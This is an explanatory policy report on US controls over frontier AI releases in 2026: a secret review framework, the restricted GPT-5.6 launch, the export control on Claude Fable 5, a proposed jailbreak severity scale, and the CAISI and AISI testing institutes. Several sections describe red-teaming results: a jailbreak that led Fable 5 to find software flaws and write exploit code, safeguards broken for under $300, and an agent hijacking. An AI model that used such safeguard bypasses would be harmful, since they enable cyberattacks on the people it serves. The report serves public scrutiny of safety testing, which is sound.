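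Some companies did get to see the review framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also cited Politico's sources, who said the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that knows what the government will ask for can prepare during training, while a smaller competitor finds out when it applies.

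In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which Semafor saw first. CBS News reported that month that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. The White House did not answer CBS News's repeated requests for comment.

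The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on 1 September when they did not produce it. Its *Complaint* (2026) described "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and argued that ordinary FOIA deadlines were too slow, because several models could pass through review before a court ruled. The White House science office soon sent 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that nearly everything of interest was blacked out.

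The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counted 30 records with 60 pages in total:

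| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cyber information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same cyber law, confidential business information |

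The index is the most informative thing the government has released about the framework, which was still unpublished in early November. It is also hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because the national security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. Either the official was wrong, the description did not cover the whole document, or someone classified it later.

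The government also named the 24 May draft order as its record of the framework's legal authority. That draft dates from three days after the cancelled signing and includes a discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal powers. Protect Democracy had requested any record identifying the legal basis, so if the search was complete, there may be no separate legal opinion on the final framework.

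### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and was limiting access at their request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

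OpenAI also objected to the practice in general. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm, the company did not want official vetting of users to be the "long-term default", but considered cooperation the best way to wider access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted launch.

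All of this preceded the finished framework, which is dated 31 July. The withheld messages about trusted partners start on 25 June, so officials were already clearing individual organisations five weeks before they had final rules. In explaining why it withheld the messages, the government says the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that the companies proposed customers and officials approved them.

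The serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch, so partners who started work on the first day of the 13-day delay would have finished about one round of repairs. That benefit is modest, and it depends on the partners having found flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The delay may also have given officials time to test the model or OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards. The cost to OpenAI was also small, at less than two weeks of public sales. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was worthwhile, because neither officials nor OpenAI had to publish what the review found.

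### Whether "voluntary" means licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the restricted launch, argued that the order had created an involuntary system of approval. It complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the foundation about regulation, reached much the same conclusion in August, arguing that the steps together created a licensing system even though no single step did. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before officials made their request to OpenAI, and a company that had just seen this happen to its closest competitor would hesitate to refuse.

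The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that a government standing between a company and its revenue can extract concessions, and that later ones may have nothing to do with security. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the partners' names are secret, so the public would not know if it had.

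The most direct reply is that no law made OpenAI wait. Ignoring a request under the order is not an offence, unlike releasing a drug without approval. Developers may also cooperate out of self-interest, which Just Security pointed out is often why companies sign up to voluntary rules. It suggested asking how the order would empower both industry and the White House. OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Altman called that process "productive". His praise is weak evidence, though, because a company that expects to need the government's goodwill again has good reason to be polite.

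Semafor's article replied differently, arguing that critics imagine a more developed system than exists. On this view, nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and the framework's real purpose is to give the government an early look at new models. This explanation fits the text of the order quite well but the GPT-5.6 case less well, because officials who only wanted an early look had no need to limit who else could use the model.

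Setting the case beside an ordinary licence makes the differences easier to see.

| | Ordinary licence set up by law | Order 14409 as written | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need permission to release? | Yes | No | OpenAI restricted its launch on request and opened it after a reported green light |
| What happens if it goes ahead anyway? | Fines or a ban | Nothing | Unknown, but Anthropic had just faced export controls |
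| Can it look up the criteria? | Usually | No, the threshold is classified | No |
| Is there a deadline? | Often | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage | The restriction lasted 13 days |
| Can it appeal? | Usually, to a court | The order creates no enforceable rights | No decision was published that anyone could appeal |

The request affected the launch much like a licence requirement would. OpenAI wanted to release a finished product, changed its plan because officials asked, and opened access once they agreed. But the request lacked the protections that make ordinary licensing tolerable for applicants, such as criteria they can read and a way to contest a refusal.

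But one case cannot show that the system is compulsory. To test that, a developer would have to turn down a request and release its model anyway. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has tried. The pressure also came from export controls, not the order, so the same request would be much easier to refuse if a court or Congress removed that threat. Reddy wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks. But for the OpenAI model, at least, officials seem to have used the threat of other powers before the voluntary system was finished.

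Stratfor warned that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A 13-day delay would hardly do that alone, but the risk is greater if every release has an unpredictable delay, because foreign customers may then prefer a slightly weaker model that they can count on getting.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. A foreign government that knew the test problems would learn which kinds of attack the NSA fears and perhaps which ones the agency can carry out. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. According to the Semafor article, a country would want to keep its government's head start in offensive and defensive cyber work private anyway.

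However, a secret threshold makes inconsistency easy to hide. Suppose two companies submit models with nearly the same cyber capabilities, and the NSA designates only one. The difference might reflect a small but real gap in the scores, a mistake, or a preference for one of the companies. Each company would know only its own result, and the public would not know either one. Officials have good reason to want their decisions trusted, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted that company's models.

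The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the terms of participation, the identity of the participants, and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. Knowing which official signs a decision, how long a review can take or how a company can object would be very useful to a company planning a launch and of little use to an attacker.

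Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. Spies and criminals could use a published list to choose whose accounts to steal, and a company may not want competitors to see its customer list. But Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview in April without any obvious harm. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and let organisations decide whether to be named.

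Unpublished rules can also change without the public noticing. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Two days earlier, the Telegraph had reported that the United States was dropping a request that developers not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's testing programme had depended on a request that the British public could not read. In November, the White House replaced Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies. She could rewrite the framework or apply it differently, and outsiders would have no earlier text to compare with her version.

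### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes two fixes that would keep the benchmark classified. The first addresses the role of the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the government has the access and expertise to catch an error.

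Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, experienced staff and past projects in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud computing in a similar way, with a separate assessor checking a service's security before an agency authorises its use.

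A developer would submit its model, one of the centres would assess it, and the NSA director would receive the assessment before deciding. If the director disagreed with the assessment, an inspector general or a congressional committee could at least read a written record of the disagreement.

The second repair is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. An electricity grid operator or the maintainer of a widely used encryption library would then presumably qualify even if it was not already a large customer of an AI company. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for its own cyber programme, so it is clearly possible to publish such criteria without helping attackers much.

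Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, buildings and staff. That seems right about the money, but time is a bigger problem. Unless the centres and the NSA work at the same time to fit the assessment within the 30 days, every covered model will reach its first partners later. The centres would also need enough specialists to assess several models at once, because companies often release competing models within days of each other.

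The centres would also be only partly independent. They don't need the developers' money, but they do need money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be good at catching technical mistakes but less reliable at resisting political pressure. The public would still have to trust a classified assessment, though from two institutions instead of one. Publishing a summary of how often the assessor and the NSA disagreed would help, without revealing anything about the test problems.

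Published criteria have smaller drawbacks. Applicants can tailor their applications to them, and a small utility may struggle with the paperwork. But an organisation that knows the criteria can challenge a refusal, which it can't do when officials work from a private customer list.

### The law that a real licence would need

A president can direct federal agencies to use the powers they have, but cannot make it an offence to release a model without approval. Congress would have to pass a law specifying which models need a licence, which agency decides and what the penalty is. If an agency claimed this power under an older, more general law, it would face the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. Controlling the release of every frontier model would surely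 be such a decision.

Developers could also invoke the First Amendment. Courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission before they publish, and they have treated some computer code as speech. They have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's trained parameters, and the argument is weaker there because the parameters are a huge file of numbers that nobody reads. Courts have also accepted permit systems with clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A mandatory version of the present arrangement, with a secret threshold and no appeal, would be hard to defend by those criteria.

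The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The administration would have to disclose the restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Such a law would give officials more formal power than Order 14409 does, but they would have to use it in public.

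## The 18-day export control on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The company switched both models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, called the ban the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, and most of the evidence behind them is still secret.

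### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to its Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call about something else with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

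On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. A person close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. However, White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of the calls. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

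Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m., though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to it, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

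### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

US export rules also cover some transfers within the country. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law can treat that as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the rule.

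Lutnick's letter applied this idea to the use of a chatbot, so American citizens could in theory have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, since a billing address doesn't show citizenship. Business customers were even harder to check, because many build the model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee might use the model through such software without logging in to Anthropic. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people it might have needed to repair the safeguards.

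Switching everything off was the safe choice because a breach carried criminal penalties and there were only hours to act. Reddie (2026) noted in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a power to control items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a rule that also applied to all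 Canadians and Britons.

The bigger legal problem is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Users send a question and get an answer, but they never receive the model's weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to run a copy. Commerce said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

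Commerce could argue that access still leaks technology because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's essay finds this unconvincing, since the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), however, calls the government's authority plausible. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology, but that argument would cover only certain answers, and Commerce restricted all use of the models. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

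The US government also restricted software exports in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies sold weaker versions abroad, foreign programmers wrote their own, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus cited this history as a warning. The parallel is imperfect because nobody could recall an encryption program once people had copied it, while Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 worldwide in an evening.

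The second precedent is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights of some advanced models under export control. The rule fits the law better, because weights are a file that someone can carry abroad, and it was public. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the change more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Thirteen months later, the same administration imposed a broader restriction on a single company by private letter.

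### The disputed finding

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly argued the government's case, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A senior official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method, according to a Semafor report relayed in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The basis for that suspicion is unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company, and that it blocks access from inside China.

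Anthropic's reply depends on the margin for error in its classifiers, which it sets to block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within this margin. A narrow but harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies Amazon's finding as minor. The method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

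Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Eight models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so government testers with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. No official seems to have published a different result.

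Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She called the order "misguided" in a post for her firm. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

In an open letter on 14 June, more than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Most of them had presumably not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what rival models can do than about the jailbreak.

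The letter is also in tension with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. The two are compatible if the jailbreak never reached the model's strongest abilities. Still, Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that those abilities were too dangerous to release, and Girnus argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

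### The proportionality test

A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities would have given the public a powerful attack tool, so the government's aim was legitimate. But the first step also requires the government to show that Fable 5 added to the danger, and the only published comparison found that it did not. Officials may have classified evidence that it did. They were also acting on a report about a day old, before anyone could be sure how broadly the method worked. That could justify a pause of several days while government testers repeated the comparison, but it is a weak reason for keeping the public model offline into a third week.

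Whether the order reduced the risk depends on the same comparison. Nobody could misuse Fable 5 while it was offline, but an attacker could have obtained what Amazon did from any of the eight other models, and no US export order can withdraw Kimi K2.7. If the jailbreak went further than Anthropic admits, the shutdown protected people. The nationality rule was poorly suited to reducing the risk, because an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. It stopped American misuse only because Anthropic could not comply without shutting the model down for everyone.

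The order is hardest to defend on the third step. Commerce could have restricted Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 alone, since a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards is weak evidence about a model that vetted partners were already using with fewer safeguards. It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start instead of two weeks later. It could also have given Anthropic a deadline to block the reported method and imposed a suspension only if the company missed it. Officials would answer that they had asked for a fix and Amodei had refused. If that is accurate, it justifies a binding order, but not one this broad.

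Officials may have had a separate reason to include Mythos 5. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked, but the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Worry about who had access to Mythos 5 would explain a nationality rule much better than a jailbreak does. That worry would also call for a different remedy, such as removing one customer or approving new ones individually.

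Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of the harm the export control caused. Anthropic's customers lost a model that some had already built into their products. American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating its return to foreign partners. Rivals abroad also benefited. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary site, reported that the Chinese company Zhipu announced a new open model within 24 hours of the ban and presented American models as unreliable for foreign customers. Zhipu's shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday, though the new model may explain much of the rise.

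These costs would be easier to weigh if the government had published more about the danger it was acting against.

| Evidence or decision | What officials or Anthropic said about it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | It started the dispute | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| The NSA's verification | An unnamed official said it confirmed the finding | No published results |
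| Use by a group linked to China | Unnamed officials suspected it, and Anthropic disputes it | No published evidence |
| The Commerce Department's assessment | An official told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks | No published assessment |
| The standard for lifting the order | Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place | No criteria |

The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, printed in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The four members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

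Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review an application for an export licence, so an application gets wider review than this order to require a licence did.

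### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The figure doesn't measure Fable 5's resistance to other jailbreaks.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this sort of damage. If Anthropic's comparison is right, its customers put up with these errors so that Fable 5 won't do something that much weaker models still do.

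Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the risk. If Anthropic quotes the researchers fairly, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that the government's order had treated as inadequate. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, but outsiders can't tell because no assessment has been published.

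A month later, the research organisation FAR.AI published the results of an independent test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held against its attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that it had broken those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI ran the test after the new classifier was introduced, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5 as Amazon found it.

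In the settlement, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power and staff for joint research. These promises may prove more valuable than the classifier, because government testers who already know a model can judge the next report about it in days. But Anthropic made them while its main product was offline, so it is hard to call them voluntary.

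### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued for days about whether the jailbreak was serious without any agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a version 1.0, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The Forum scores each of four axes from 0 to 3, gives an overall rating from low to critical, and is taking comments until 21 December. Anthropic's June draft described the axes like this:

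| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes specialist knowledge | The method is already online |

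Capability gain is the same thing as marginal risk, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about it. If a scale had been in place on 12 June, both sides would have known which test to run first.

A jailbreak's overall rating depends on how its four scores are combined. Suppose a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else. Adding the scores gives 9 out of 12, a high total even though attackers gain nothing new. Multiplying them gives 0, which is right in this case, but it would also give 0 to a very dangerous jailbreak that only one research team knew about, because its discoverability is 0. It would be safer to look at capability gain first and use the other three scores to decide how fast to respond.

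The rating could then determine the response. For example, a jailbreak with no capability gain could wait for the next routine update. One that unlocked a single dangerous task and took great skill to use might call for a fix within days and a report to CAISI. The developer would only switch off the affected functions at once, or the whole model if that failed, for a broad and easy jailbreak already circulating. Anthropic's own commitment is less detailed. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, the company will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

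An outside body would need to score jailbreaks on such a scale, or at least check the scores, before officials could fairly rely on them to withdraw a model. Anthropic would have scored Amazon's finding low, and Sacks would have scored it high. Developers have reason to rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor, while a competitor has reason to exaggerate them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, but it also sells its own AI models.

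### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been in conflict with the Trump administration for months before Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. It had never given an American company that label before. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

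Critics suspected that the export order was another punishment of Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated it and wrote that every day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision, according to CyberScoop.

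Officials denied that the controls were linked to the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support them. The warning came from a major investor in Anthropic, not from one of its political opponents. The controls lasted 18 days, which is short for a punishment. Two weeks after the order, officials also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to restrict GPT-5.6. But they did not back that request with criminal penalties, as they had the order to Anthropic. The administration attributes that difference to Amodei's refusal to cooperate, and his critics in government may simply have been less patient with him.

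The public evidence doesn't settle the motive. If Commerce had published a standard and applied it to every developer, the charge would have been much easier to answer, because outsiders could have checked whether a rival whose model had the same jailbreak would have received the same letter. Kessler did not offer Congress such a standard in July. He said that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but that for now companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers did not follow the June executive order's voluntary process.

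## Government testing institutes and what they publish

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has not published an assessment of Claude Fable 5. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests many of the same models and publishes far more about them. The two institutes have agreed to share their work. Neither has legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

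### Small budgets and voluntary access

CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early in Trump's second term. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. No law sets out its duties, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes as managing voluntary agreements with developers, testing American and foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Nobody in government or industry has to act on its findings.

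AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judged it more influential. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

Britain's AISI has a much larger budget than the US CAISI and more than three times as many staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press reporting in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year loan, and AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of somewhere between $80 million and $90 million.

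Both institutes get unreleased models because developers choose to provide them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what a company can gain from this. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, but when the team combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, about half of its attempts succeeded. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the customer on other websites.

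The American centre, CAISI, does not lack skill. But Transformer noted that the system cards developers published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

| | CAISSI, United States | AISI, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | DSIT |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
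| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Head in late 2026 | NIST's director, as acting head | Henry de Zoete, chief executive |
| Model results published since June 2026 | A joint report with AISI on a Chinese model | Reports on American and Chinese models, and on an accident in its own testing |

### How CAISI went quiet

CAISI's leadership changed twice in 2026 before the centre was renamed. In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign four days after he took over. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

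*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to halt its public model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order on voluntary testing. The instruction came within about a week of the order. On White House instructions, CAISI had already removed an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. It continued testing models internally.

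This account comes from unnamed sources, who also said that some officials attributed the halt to Cairncross wanting more control over testing. Those officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued inside the administration for preserving the centre's role. If the halt was only meant to last until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August, when the White House declared the framework final. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and ABC News reported the same complaint in November.

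The halt was partial. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and updated the page in August. NIST also continued its wider public work. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a new NIST programme for grading models in selected areas.

In October, Scale AI published a test it had developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale put to about 30 frontier models. The models answered roughly half of the questions accurately, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government chose the subject, but Scale, which sells testing services, decided what to release. A public body can therefore contribute to public evidence while keeping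 its own assessments private.

CAISI's independence is now in doubt too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since the president could get findings sooner even if no one else sees them.

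A bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish or ignore. The bill would protect the public's access to results only if Congress also required the centre to publish them.

### A simulated attack, step by step

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attacker must get into one machine, use what is there to reach the next, and keep going for hours or days.

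AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. Experts designed a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimated that a skilled person would need 20 hours to carry it out. AISI gives the model access to the network, tells it to attack and lets it process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The testers count the steps it completes, then repeat the test.

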